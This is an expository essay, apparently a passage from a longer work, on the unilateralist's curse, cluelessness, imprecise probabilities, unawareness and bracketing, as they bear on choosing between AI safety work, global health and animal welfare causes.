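*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the curse to a race between two developers of AGI. In its model, if a developer considers itself safer than its rival, it has more reason to race when it thinks a catastrophe would be worse. The more worried developer can therefore be the more eager to go first, even if its own safety research is inadequate. This fits a common argument among founders of AI companies, that someone more careless will build AGI first if they don't, but the model doesn't show how many founders acted on that argument.

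Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse does much damage in most of life, because institutions have often adapted to it. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where such checks are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups.

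### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias towards acting. They describe three ways to follow it.

One option is for everyone to share their evidence and discuss it. This takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the danger. People can also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

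Another option is for each actor to correct their own estimate without consulting anyone. They assume that their estimate is the highest, since their decision only makes a difference if everyone else has declined, and ask what the step would be worth in that case. In one version of the model, the true values and the errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor should then go ahead only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, or above 1 when four could. Real people rarely know these quantities or how many others face the same choice, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that the calculation may usually be infeasible.

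The remaining option is to keep your own opinion but let the group decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of the ten actors may decide, the chance of the harmful step falls from 65% to 10%. A majority vote cuts it to about 1 in 7,000, provided the errors are independent. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

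A vote limited to those able to take the step may favour action, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. Deferring to existing laws instead may let the most permissive country decide for the world.

The most serious drawback of conformity is that it also stops people who are right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues admit history doesn't clearly support their principle. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse partly corrected for it. On that view,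 the right amount of conformity depends on the setting, and a field that rewards originality probably needs more conformity than one that punishes dissent.

### Judging one's own project

Someone who works in a field that does good overall can't conclude that their own project does good. Among the 10,000 independent projects, about 4,900 do harm even when the total is well above zero. Learning that the field had done good would raise the estimate for any one project from 51% to 51.03%. If all the projects sometimes followed one shared source, as in Karge's model, the news would also mean that the source was right, but the estimate would still rise only to about 56%.

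Asking others for advice can improve those odds, especially if the advisers would make different mistakes. According to *Odds Law*, if their mistakes have a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is only about as steady as ten independent people. So someone unsure about a project will often learn more from a well-informed critic outside their circle than from another colleague who has read the same papers.

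Most research projects leave other people time to judge the results and decide whether to use them. Advice matters more before an irreversible step, such as releasing a dangerous method. Anyone considering such a step should ask who else could have taken it already, and why they haven't. Perhaps nobody else has had the idea, but if ten capable people considered it and decided against it, their restraint is evidence that the step is a mistake.

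## When the probability cannot be pinned down

Good advice can correct an estimate that is a few points off, but it helps less when the evidence doesn't support any particular estimate. Some philosophers think that anyone who tries to improve the distant future is usually in this position. If they are right, the calculations so far have no probability to start from.

An estimate of 51% can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,100 of 10,000 tosses and another in 51 of 100. The best estimate for the next toss is about 51% in both cases, so a bet on either coin is worth the same. Now suppose each coin lands heads in only 40 of its next 100 tosses. The estimate for the first coin falls to 50.9%, and the estimate for the second falls to 45.5%. The first estimate is more resilient, meaning new evidence moves it less. Schmied admitted that his 60% estimate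 for AI safety had very little resilience.

Low resilience is a good reason to look for more evidence before betting. But someone who has to bet now, and whose estimate for heads is 51%, still thinks heads slightly more likely than tails. A person with no grounds for preferring 51% to 49% can't say which is more likely, and can't call the odds exactly even either, because that would also require grounds. Philosophers call this condition cluelessness when it concerns which of two actions has the better total consequences.

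### Effects that cancel out in expectation

Some unforeseeable effects don't make us clueless in a way that matters. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child it is. Everything the child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady. The effects don't fade over time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation.

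The later effects won't actually cancel out, either. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 and sets off 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The later effects typically add up to about +100 or −100, far more than the original benefit, so the total is positive only about 50.4% of the time. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that any given action will turn out better than another.

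But the expected value of helping is still 1, because the later effects average out to zero. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we can still decide by consequences despite it.

Greaves's reasoning needs some version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The philosopher James Lenman rejects the principle, partly because it can contradict itself. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if the options are ten different colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Someone who rejected every version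 would have no reason to trust a medical trial, since standard statistical methods start from an assumption of this kind. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions.

A LessWrong commenter took figures such as 51% and "50+ε" as a hint that the world is close to fractal, with good and bad outcomes so finely mixed that the slightest change in an action can turn one into the other. On this view, the long-run effects of any action are so unpredictable that its odds are near even and it is neutral in expectation. The last step doesn't follow, because helping the old lady has near-even odds but an expected value of 1. Another commenter replied that alignment might still be possible in such a world if a system keeps measuring its distance from the target and correcting itself. This self-correction would help with accidents along the way but wouldn't fix a badly chosen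 target.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are specific reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, other specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is saving children from malaria, which changes the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and the two sets of arguments are not symmetrical.

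The licensing law for AI developers has the same structure. One argument is that it would help to contain misaligned systems, and the other is that it would concentrate power. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply to them. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires equal confidence in a claim and its denial just because the arguments are inconclusive.

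Karnofsky has doubts of both kinds. The risk of annoying the wrong official is a case of simple cluelessness, like the example of the old lady, while the question of whether to concentrate or spread control over AI is a case of complex cluelessness.

Greaves is unsure how seriously to take complex cluelessness. Governments face it when they decide whether to go to war, and individuals face it when they decide whether to take a job, have a child or give up caffeine. Most people accept that such decisions are partly arbitrary and get on with them. So effective altruists may be making too much of their discomfort, or it may have another cause. Greaves also allows that a sceptic may be right that a rational person just settles on a probability and maximizes expected value as usual.

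### A range instead of a number

The main alternative to settling on a number is imprecise probability, which represents a degree of belief by a set or range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence about a project rules out any probability of doing good below 0.45 or above 0.57, but doesn't favour any figure in between. If the project is certain to have an effect, its expected value is (2p − 1)S, which runs from

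−0.10S to +0.14S.

Abstaining is worth 0. Acting is better at some probabilities in the range and worse at others, so neither choice is determinately better.

This differs from a tie, where the smallest piece of good news would make acting better. Here, if good news raises the whole range by one percentage point, the project's value runs from −0.08S to +0.16S, which is still negative at one end. To raise the bottom of the range to 50%, the news would have to be at least 1.22 times as likely if the project were good as if it were bad.

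DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter in favour of pausing AI development. Someone who can't tell whether a pause would raise or lower existential risk learns that the letter has grown from about 34,000 signatures to 40,000. DiGiovanni thinks they could reasonably remain undecided. One critic disagreed, saying he would have learned something if the number had grown faster than he expected. He described his own wavering as low resilience, meaning that his estimate changes whenever he thinks about it, and he is content to act on whatever it is when he stops. DiGiovanni thinks there may be no correct estimate to find by thinking further.

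The midpoint of the range is an unreliable guide, because someone who can't say what the probability is can hardly be sure where the range ends. Here the midpoint is 51%, but if the lower end were 0.41, the midpoint would be 49% and the project would be worth −0.02S.

### What the maximality rule permits

People who use a range of probabilities need a new decision rule. Under the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. In the example above, the rule permits both acting and abstaining. If the range ran from 0.51 to 0.57, it would require acting.

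In *Maximal cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen (2019) argues that the rule is too plausible to dismiss and permits far more than effective altruists suppose. His argument depends on how many people could live in the future. He cites Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, which makes a change of one part in 10¹⁶ worth at least one life. A charity that saves a thousand lives therefore loses its clear advantage if, on even one probability in the set, it also raises the risk of extinction by more than one part in 10¹³. Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule that out. So the rule doesn't require an impartial donor to prefer a charity that provides malaria nets even over one that grants the wishes of sick children.

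Working directly on the distant future may not avoid the problem. Mogensen is sceptical that the rule would require such work, because nobody has, or can expect to get, good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims. He accepts that he can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and says his argument rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to think that effective altruists' usual conclusions are true, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how little we know.

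Greaves considers the same rule under another name, along with two others. One is stricter and forbids any option that does worse than an alternative at even one probability, so it would forbid both acting and abstaining. Under the other, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. She finds this last rule the most promising account of why these choices feel so uncomfortable. If both options were simply permissible, we could pick one at random without discomfort.

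The maximality rule can permit someone to pass up a guaranteed gain when they make several choices one at a time. Mogensen illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose someone thinks the probability of an event lies anywhere from 30% to 70%, and knows in advance that they will be offered two bets in a row. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. But each bet on its own has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the rule permits turning down both and ending up with nothing. A funder, or anyone else choosing several projects, could make the same mistake by separately judging two projects whose risks cancel out.

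Another rule compares options only by their worst expected value. Someone who followed it and planned ahead would take both bets. In the 0.45 to 0.57 example, the rule would forbid acting, because acting is worth −0.10S at worst and abstaining is worth 0. Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such extreme pessimism.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni thinks the difficulty would remain even if someone had weighed every known consideration. He argues this in a 2025 series of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. He uses "unawareness" for consequences that nobody has thought of and for those people have imagined only vaguely. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, covers a vast number of possible histories, some much worse than others.

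An expected value requires a list of outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. Adding "something else" easily completes the list, but its value is hard to estimate. Suppose the known outcomes of a project have a combined probability of 70% and an average value of 10, and "something else" has the remaining 30%. The project is worth 7 if "something else" is worth 0, −8 if it is worth −50, and 22 if it is worth 50. DiGiovanni thinks choosing 0 is as arbitrary as choosing many other figures.

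DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, therefore replaces the single figure with a range that allows for unawareness. He would suspend judgement between two options unless one is better under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details.

He expects the range to be very wide for large-scale altruism. People can infer little about what they have missed from what they already know, and the ideas they have had are not a fair sample, because people notice what interests them. He also notes that effective altruists have often discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. He doubts that even broad aims such as promoting wisdom and cooperation are safe, although Wiblin, Bostrom and Tomasik all chose such aims because the aims seemed unlikely to backfire. One danger he raises is commitment races, in which rivals hurry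 to bind themselves to threats before the other side can. In a comment on DiGiovanni's 2026 summary, Schmied said he had thought about these dangers a little and doubted that they outweighed the apparent benefits.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restated the argument in June as three claims. First, an impartial reason to prefer an action has to be a reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up every consequence, would give the action a higher expected value. Second, if our own picture of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say what this ideal self would conclude. Third, our picture of the consequences of any two actions is that coarse. Together, these claims imply that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

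In July a reader asked whether people are always in this position. DiGiovanni replied that, from an impartial point of view, they probably are at present, though he thought it plausible that much more evidence and better models would change this for some actions. He thinks someone without impartial reasons can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on the total, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

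One objection is that the same argument would stop people from eating a sandwich, since that might also have consequences they haven't thought of. DiGiovanni answers that we understand food well and have a long record of eating it safely. A critic replied that nobody can measure how much they have failed to think of, even about sandwiches, and that every sandwich is new in some respect. The critic is right that nobody can prove there is no unknown danger, but people have seen the results of billions of meals, and nobody has seen how any attempt to improve the next billion years turned out.

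### Living with ranges

The Effective Altruism Forum invited critiques of the argument and discussed the results in its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) counts 76 essays. The judges withheld a special prize of up to $50,000 and reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. Another was Jesse Clifton, who had collaborated with him on related work and had stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 over similar doubts. The third, Mogensen, had no part in the posts.

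The winner, Elliott Thornley, accepted ranges of probability but argued that they still justify some preferences. His idea works in a simple case. Suppose a campaign for a law is worth (2p − 1)S, a campaign against it is worth the opposite, and doing neither is worth −0.01S because it forfeits a grant. If p may be anything from 0.45 to 0.57, each campaign is better than doing neither at some values of p and worse at others. But choosing a campaign by tossing a coin is worth 0 at every p, so the coin toss is preferable to doing neither, and DiGiovanni's conclusion is too strong.

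One judge called the argument neat but doubted that it would help much with real decisions. The argument rules out options that are not best at any probability, but leaves those that are best at one probability and terrible at another. The judge gave the example of staying at a relatively responsible AI company. That might be the best choice on one view of the facts but a terrible one on another, under which it would be better to leave and push for a pause.

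Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that the maximality rule is too sensitive to outliers, because it permits abstaining even if all but one of the probabilities in a set favour acting. He proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths. For the 0.45 to 0.57 project, the score is 0.02S/0.12S, or about 0.17. A score above 1 would mean that acting was better throughout the range, so 0.17 is a weak preference for acting. Aldred and Tremlett include a judge's objection that the ends of a real range are too vague for such a calculation. Changing the lower end from 0.45 to 0.41 would make the score about −0.13, a weak preference for abstaining.

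### Acting on a best guess

Other critics reject ranges and defend the best guess, often arguing that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni quotes Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, who imagines having to name an exact minute with a gun to his head. Soares agrees that this demands more precision than anyone has, but says you should still pick the minute as well as you can. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give anyone an impartial reason to prefer one option over another. Someone forced to choose could toss a coin, or ask which option is more honest.

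Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman defend precise estimates because they think people who use them make better decisions. Forecasting offers some evidence for this, since people have beaten chance on hard questions about world politics. Lewis thinks similar reasoning should at least produce better-than-nothing guesses about which actions do more good. DiGiovanni doubts that success on those questions carries over to the whole future. Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years out supports this doubt.

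A more general version of Lewis's argument treats predictability as a matter of degree, from dice through world politics to the distant future. On this version, estimates make sense everywhere on that scale, and someone who knows less should move their estimate closer to 50% rather than give it up. Karnofsky does roughly this. When the stakes are large, even a tiny edge over 50% can justify a career, but a range that includes 50% can't.

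The same defender argued that a judgement can be well founded before anyone can explain it, as when mathematicians sense that a conjecture is true long before they can prove it. But mathematicians learn whose hunches to trust because they eventually find many of the proofs. No one has learned this way whose hunches about the distant future to trust.

Assuming that the unknown consequences cancel out is a good answer to simple cluelessness, but it doesn't cover cases with specific reasons on both sides. Many people would make this assumption, and MacAskill makes it about the effects of changing who is born over thousands of years. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new consequence should change what we expect of the others, so the unknown ones can't stay perfectly balanced. A reader replied that if new discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni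 answered that the discoveries point in several directions and that their net effect is unclear, which is different from having no effect.

The best-guess defender tested the idea with two piles of objects that he couldn't see. The person who made them is right-handed, which might make the right pile heavier, but she reads from left to right, which might make the left one heavier. He was content to call their expected weights equal. A commenter then asked whether he would change his bet if a breeze blew a little dust from one pile to the other. If the expected weights really were equal, he should now bet that the pile that gained the dust is heavier. That is harmless in a bet about piles, but it would be strange to choose between two careers on such slight evidence.

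DiGiovanni also answers Greaves and MacAskill, who defended longtermism again in 2025. He summarizes their reply as saying that unawareness is no worse for precise expected values than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities against one another. He thinks this overlooks that we can say exactly which outcomes we are weighing under ordinary uncertainty, but not under unawareness. His objection doesn't apply to every case. An insurer can set money aside for kinds of loss that nobody has imagined, because past surprises give some idea of how large the next ones will be. But we have no past surprises of the right kind for the distant future.

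### Betting that the argument is wrong

A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary argued that whether we are clueless makes no difference to what we should do. If we are clueless, it doesn't matter what we do, and if we aren't, we should do whatever looked best before. Suppose someone gives the cluelessness argument a 70% chance of being right, and their project is worth 0.02S if the argument is wrong. On this reasoning, the project is still worth 0.3 × 0.02S, or 0.006S, and no other option is worth more.

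The wager works only if nothing is at stake when we are clueless. But if being clueless would lead someone to give more weight to honesty, or to helping the people around them, they have something to lose by carrying on as before. To decide, they would have to compare the value of keeping a promise with 0.006S, and the commenters didn't agree on how to do that.

The advice to carry on also depends on where the argument goes wrong. According to DiGiovanni, people who accept bracketing, which means setting aside the effects they are clueless about, should arguably put causes with near-term benefits first. Those who think we should form a best guess about everything should look for work that still seems good after they account for as many far-fetched considerations as possible. Others may think that only cautious steps, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, avoid the problem.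 Any of these answers might require someone now working on AI safety to change jobs.

### Looking only as far as we can see

*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, one of the competition essays, accepts that nobody can estimate the total value of an action. It argues that altruists can still choose rationally by weighing every consequence they can say something about and ignoring the rest. The essay compares this with assuming that nature is regular. Nobody can prove that it is, but if it isn't, no method of learning about the world will work, so we lose nothing by assuming it.

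The essay says that consequences beyond the horizon matter but can't guide a decision, any more than events we have no power to affect. It recommends learning more to extend the horizon. For AI safety, the horizon might fall around the 20 to 50 years for which Wiblin suggested 60/40 odds. That is long enough to include a catastrophe that killed everyone alive, but safety work would lose most of its claim to be vastly more important than other work, because that claim depends on the distant future.

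A commenter objected that this is no longer impartial altruism, because improving part of the world with no idea whether the whole gets better is a different aim and needs its own justification. The commenter also doubted that there is only one horizon. Reducing consumption of animal products may be good for farmed animals and bad for wild ones, and the total effect is unclear. Each effect is clear enough on its own to fall within the horizon, but the two together are not. The essay's test doesn't determine which effect to leave out, and whether the action looks good or bad depends on that choice.

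### Two people at 53% and 45%

In another exchange, one writer imagined that he put the chance that promoting longtermism does good at 53%, while Alice put it at 45%. By the earlier formula, assuming the work is certain to have an effect, it is worth 0.06S by his estimate and −0.10S by Alice's, so he has some reason to do it and she has some reason to stop him. Neither is clueless, because each has an estimate to act on. The writer granted that if both were wrong to hold such exact estimates, neither would know what to do. He concluded that the dispute is about whether people should have precise probabilities at all.

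The disagreement alone doesn't settle that. Alice may know something he doesn't, so they should compare notes before either acts. If they share everything they know and still disagree, that is evidence that what they know doesn't determine the answer. People who favour precise probabilities might then tell them to keep their own figures or to average them, which gives 49% and implies that the work is slightly harmful in expectation. People who favour ranges could treat everything from 45% to 53% as reasonable, and the maximality rule would then permit either doing the work or leaving it alone.

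If each spends the same amount of money opposing the other, their efforts may cancel out. The writer suggested that Alice might instead offer a trade in which they work on something they both value. They could agree to that without first deciding whether either was justified in using an exact probability.

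## Small-scope causes and the case for judging by foreseeable effects

A project that both of them value would probably be smaller, such as preventing malaria or getting hens out of cages. Similarly, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants "a small-scope, robustly positive impact" should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty.

He puts even malaria nets close to 50/50 on doing more good than harm over all future generations, so he didn't mean that such work has a reliable sign however we judge it. Nets look much safer than AI safety work mainly because people judge them by their effect on the children who would otherwise catch malaria in the next few years.

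Scope explains only part of the difference, because people in these causes also agree more than people in AI do about what counts as progress. But agreement doesn't prevent side effects that everyone has overlooked, and Karnofsky considers the breadth of judgement the bigger issue.

He also separates causes by how soon and how visibly they produce results. He loses interest in other long shots, such as scientific projects that might show nothing for 50 years, because anyone willing to accept that much uncertainty could work on AI instead. He feels that AI is partly not comparable with global poverty or farm animals. If he had an incredible opportunity to help in one of those causes, he wouldn't drop it for mediocre AI work that he disliked. Wiblin pointed out that advanced AI might overtake some slow research, such as technology meant to end factory farming in 10 or 20 years. However, a malaria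 cure in the 2030s would come too late for a child who dies this year.

### What follows from saving a life

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) lists some possible effects if nets save enough lives to increase the population. Economic and technological progress might speed up, but people might also damage the environment, use up resources or become harder to govern. Parents whose children survive may have fewer children, which would make the population increase and all of these effects smaller.

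Another side effect needs no forecast about distant generations. People who survive malaria eat, and some of what they eat comes from farms where animals suffer. Suppose a person eats c animals a year, and each animal's life on the farm is as bad as losing h good years of human life. A year of life saved is then worth

1 − ch,

which is positive as long as h is less than 1/c. For someone who eats five chickens a year, the limit is a fifth of a year, so saving the person is good unless one chicken's life is as bad as the loss of about ten weeks of good human life. For someone who eats 500 farmed shrimp a year, the limit is about 18 hours per shrimp. Most people would say that neither animal's suffering comes near its limit, but people who give animals a lot of weight might disagree.

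So when we say that global health has a reliable sign over the next few decades, we also have to say whose welfare we are counting.

Side effects can also be good. When Karnofsky was starting GiveWell, people told him that it was "completely nuts" to work on it if you understood the situation with AI. He thinks GiveWell's success ended up helping AI safety in many ways. Open Philanthropy has also made grants for other reasons that became big wins for its work on global catastrophes. Karnofsky cofounded both organizations, so he is not a neutral judge. And if AI safety work is about as likely to do harm as good over the long run, so is whatever GiveWell contributed to it.

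### What follows from helping animals

Work on farm animals has the same difficulty because it may also affect wild animals. If people eat fewer animal products, some farmland may return to the wild, which could increase wild animal suffering.

Vasco Grilo, who estimates the effects of projects to help animals, has analyzed a case that seems much safer. Some farms now stun shrimp with electricity before killing them. Nobody has to eat less shrimp for this to help, and Grilo thinks it is one of the projects that most clearly increase welfare. He measures the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of healthy human life. He estimates that stunning is worth 0.00144 QALYs per shrimp, or about 0.136 QALYs per kilogram at 94.3 shrimp to the kilogram.

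But stunning may make shrimp slightly more expensive, and some customers may switch to farmed fish. Producing fish instead of shrimp changes land use, and so how many ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes live in the soil. Grilo estimates that each kilogram switched changes the welfare of those animals by 364 QALYs. If customers switch more than about one kilogram in 2,700 (0.136 divided by 364), the effect on soil animals is larger than the benefit to the shrimp. He isn't sure whether the total effect is good or bad.

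That result depends heavily on weighting each animal by the square root of its number of neurons, the same method that turned Brauner and Grosse-Holz's projection of the future negative. A nematode has only a few hundred neurons and may feel nothing. Grilo's figures don't show that stunning shrimp is a mistake, but they do show that an intervention can be called "robustly positive" when only its effect on the shrimp is clearly good.

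### Setting aside what we can't judge

Many people would answer that we should act on the effects we can foresee and ignore the rest. Kollin, DiGiovanni and their coauthors try to turn this intuition into a rule, which they call bracketing. Someone who follows it sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the others.

Bracketing doesn't mean caring less about the future. A harm we could confidently predict for the year 3000 would count in full, but an effect next year would count for nothing if we had no idea whether it was good or bad. A discount rate, which makes effects count for less the later they come, would get both cases wrong.

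Kollin and colleagues use Mogensen's example of a choice between two charities to illustrate the problem. The Against Malaria Foundation provides bed nets, and Make-A-Wish grants wishes to sick children. The choice affects one child who might get malaria, one child who might get a wish, and future people, who will be much worse off if resources run out.

| Donation to | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
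|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The charities differ in how likely they make it that resources run out. After a donation to Make-A-Wish, the probability is 30%, so that donation is worth

1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6.

Saving lives might add to the population and so use up more resources, but nobody knows by how much. The probability after a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 80%. If that probability is d, the donation is worth 10 − 100d + 50(1 − d), or 60 − 150d, which ranges from 15 when d is 30% to −60 when d is 80%.

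The malaria charity is better if d is below 36% and worse if d is above 36%. The range for d includes values on both sides of that threshold, so neither charity is determinately better, and the maximality rule permits choosing either.

A donor who brackets sets aside the column for future people, because only that column is in doubt, and compares 10 with 1, which clearly favors the malaria charity. The numbers are invented, but many real choices may have this structure, where the comparison is easy until adding the distant future makes it impossible.

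### Whom to leave out

The simplest way to do this is to consider each beneficiary separately, drop everyone for whom we can't say which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this bottom-up bracketing, and it can give badly wrong answers.

Suppose someone will toss a coin whose probability of heads could, for all we know, be anything from 0 to 1. Option A gives Ann 1 for certain. It also gives Ben 10 if the coin lands heads, or Cara 10 if it lands tails. Option B gives Ann nothing, but it gives Cara 20 on heads or Ben 20 on tails. We can't say which option is better for Ben, or which is better for Cara, so we leave both people out of the comparison. A is better for Ann, so we choose A. But the total is 11 under A and 20 under B, whichever way the coin lands.

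The paper therefore favors top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups whose combined welfare we can compare. In the coin example, we can compare the total for all three people, so we choose B and leave nobody out. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children, because adding future people makes the comparison impossible. Top-down bracketing agrees with the ordinary comparison of totals whenever that comparison has a clear answer.

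Top-down bracketing has an odd consequence for anyone who divides up their decisions. Add a fourth person, Dan, who also gets 1 for certain from A and nothing from B. If we consider only Ann and Ben, top-down bracketing favours A, because only Ann's interest is clear. If we consider only Cara and Dan, it favours A again, because of Dan. But if we consider all four together, it favours B, which is worth 20, while A is worth 12. Two departments of a foundation, each responsible for one of these pairs, would both choose A and get the worse result. The authors accept this, since Ben and Cara together provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone.

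Sometimes there is more than one largest group, and an option that is better for one is worse for another. Suppose we are clueless about the total effect of a campaign against eating animal products. The campaign looks good if we consider the group that contains the farmed animals, but bad if we consider the group that contains the wild animals that may suffer because of it. Top-down bracketing then gives no answer. Global health could have the same problem if the people saved by nets eat enough farmed animals. People who use bracketing therefore still have to investigate side effects, because the result depends on which ones they can judge.

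One entrant in the Effective Altruism Forum's cluelessness competition argued that before people bracket effects they can't judge, they should check why they can't judge them. Scientists know little about the welfare of shrimp and crabs, for example, partly because industry and funders have had little reason to ask. If we set aside every effect that nobody has studied, we would ignore the animals that researchers already neglect.

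### From bracketing to near-term causes

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. We can usually say something about how our actions will affect people in the next few years, but usually not people in the distant future, so we set the distant future aside. Three of the four authors were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on the distant future, so the conclusion was inconvenient for them.

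Longtermists can reply that some distant outcomes are easy to judge. Human extinction, for example, would permanently settle the future. The paper answers that knowing an outcome is bad doesn't tell us which actions make it less likely. It cites Simon Friederich, who argues that attempts to prevent catastrophes often have complicated effects. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research on new pathogens, meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a biological weapon. Even warning people about a danger can give ideas to those who want to cause it.

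The disagreement is partly about how wide a reasonable range of estimates can be. In a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range includes a figure as low as one life saved per $100,000 spent on AI risk. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, and they think the consequences nobody has thought of should widen the range further. If the range includes zero and negative numbers, work on AI risk no longer has a clear advantage over even a modest project with predictable benefits.

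But bracketing doesn't automatically rule out AI safety, since an AI catastrophe might kill people who are alive today. Suppose a $1 million project lowers the chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades by one in ten million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 800 lives on average. The same money spent on nets, at a few thousand dollars per life, saves a few hundred. Under these assumptions, the AI safety project saves more lives even if we count only people alive today.

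The result changes if the project could just as reasonably raise the risk by one in ten million. We would then be clueless about its effect on nearly everyone alive, so bracketing would set them aside. The children who would have received nets still have a clear reason to prefer the nets, so bracketing would favour the nets. DiGiovanni replied similarly to a reader who raised AI risk. He doubts that we know of any project that lowers the risk in expectation, and suspects that even if we did, the best animal charities would do more good in the near term.

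For people who bracket, the choice depends heavily on effects over the 20 to 50 years for which Wiblin suggested odds of 60/40. If he is right and the evidence is firm enough to rule out odds below even, some AI safety work could compete with bed nets on near-term benefits alone. If the evidence supports only a range that includes 50%, people who bracket would give the money to bed nets or animal causes instead.

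### Rankings that go in circles

Bracketing can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kollin and colleagues give an example of this with two people and a chance event whose probability could be anything. The event here is again a coin toss.

| Option | Ann | Ben, if heads | Ben, if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We can't say whether A or B is better for Ben, or for Ann and Ben together, so we follow Ann's preference for A. For the same reason, we follow her preference for B over C. But whichever way the coin lands, Ben gains more from having C instead of A than Ann loses, so we choose C over A. These choices form a circle because we leave Ben out of the first two comparisons but include him in the third.

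Some philosophers say that "better than" can't go in circles because of what the words mean. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a rule about what to choose, without claiming that one option is better than another. A second objection is that nobody can choose from a circle, since every option loses to another. Kollin and colleagues suggest a rule that excludes an option only if a rival beats it and also beats everything that option beats. All three options survive this test, but a slightly worse copy of A doesn't. Someone with this ranking can therefore make a choice, but the ranking doesn't help them decide which of the three to take.

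The most serious objection is that a person with a circular ranking can end up with a sure loss. Suppose you have A, and someone offers to swap it for A−, which is the same as A but slightly worse for everyone. If you refuse, they will offer B. If you refuse B too, they will offer C.

You might work backwards from the last offer. You would take C there, since C beats A. At the second offer, then, you are choosing between B and C, and you would take B. So at the first offer you are choosing between A− and B. Ann prefers A−, and you can't say which is better for Ben, so you accept A−. But A− is worse than A, which you started with and could have kept by refusing every offer.

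The proposed solution is to compare whole plans instead of single swaps, and to compare their totals before applying bracketing. The total is higher under C than under A or A− whichever way the coin lands, so this rules out any plan that ends with A or A− when C is available. That leaves B and C. Bracketing then favors B because Ann prefers it, so you refuse A− and take B.

This prevents the sure loss, but the plan tells you to turn down A−, which bracketing ranks above B in a straight choice between the two. The authors think this is acceptable because the comparison of totals should come first whenever it has a clear answer. They aren't confident that theirs is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices.

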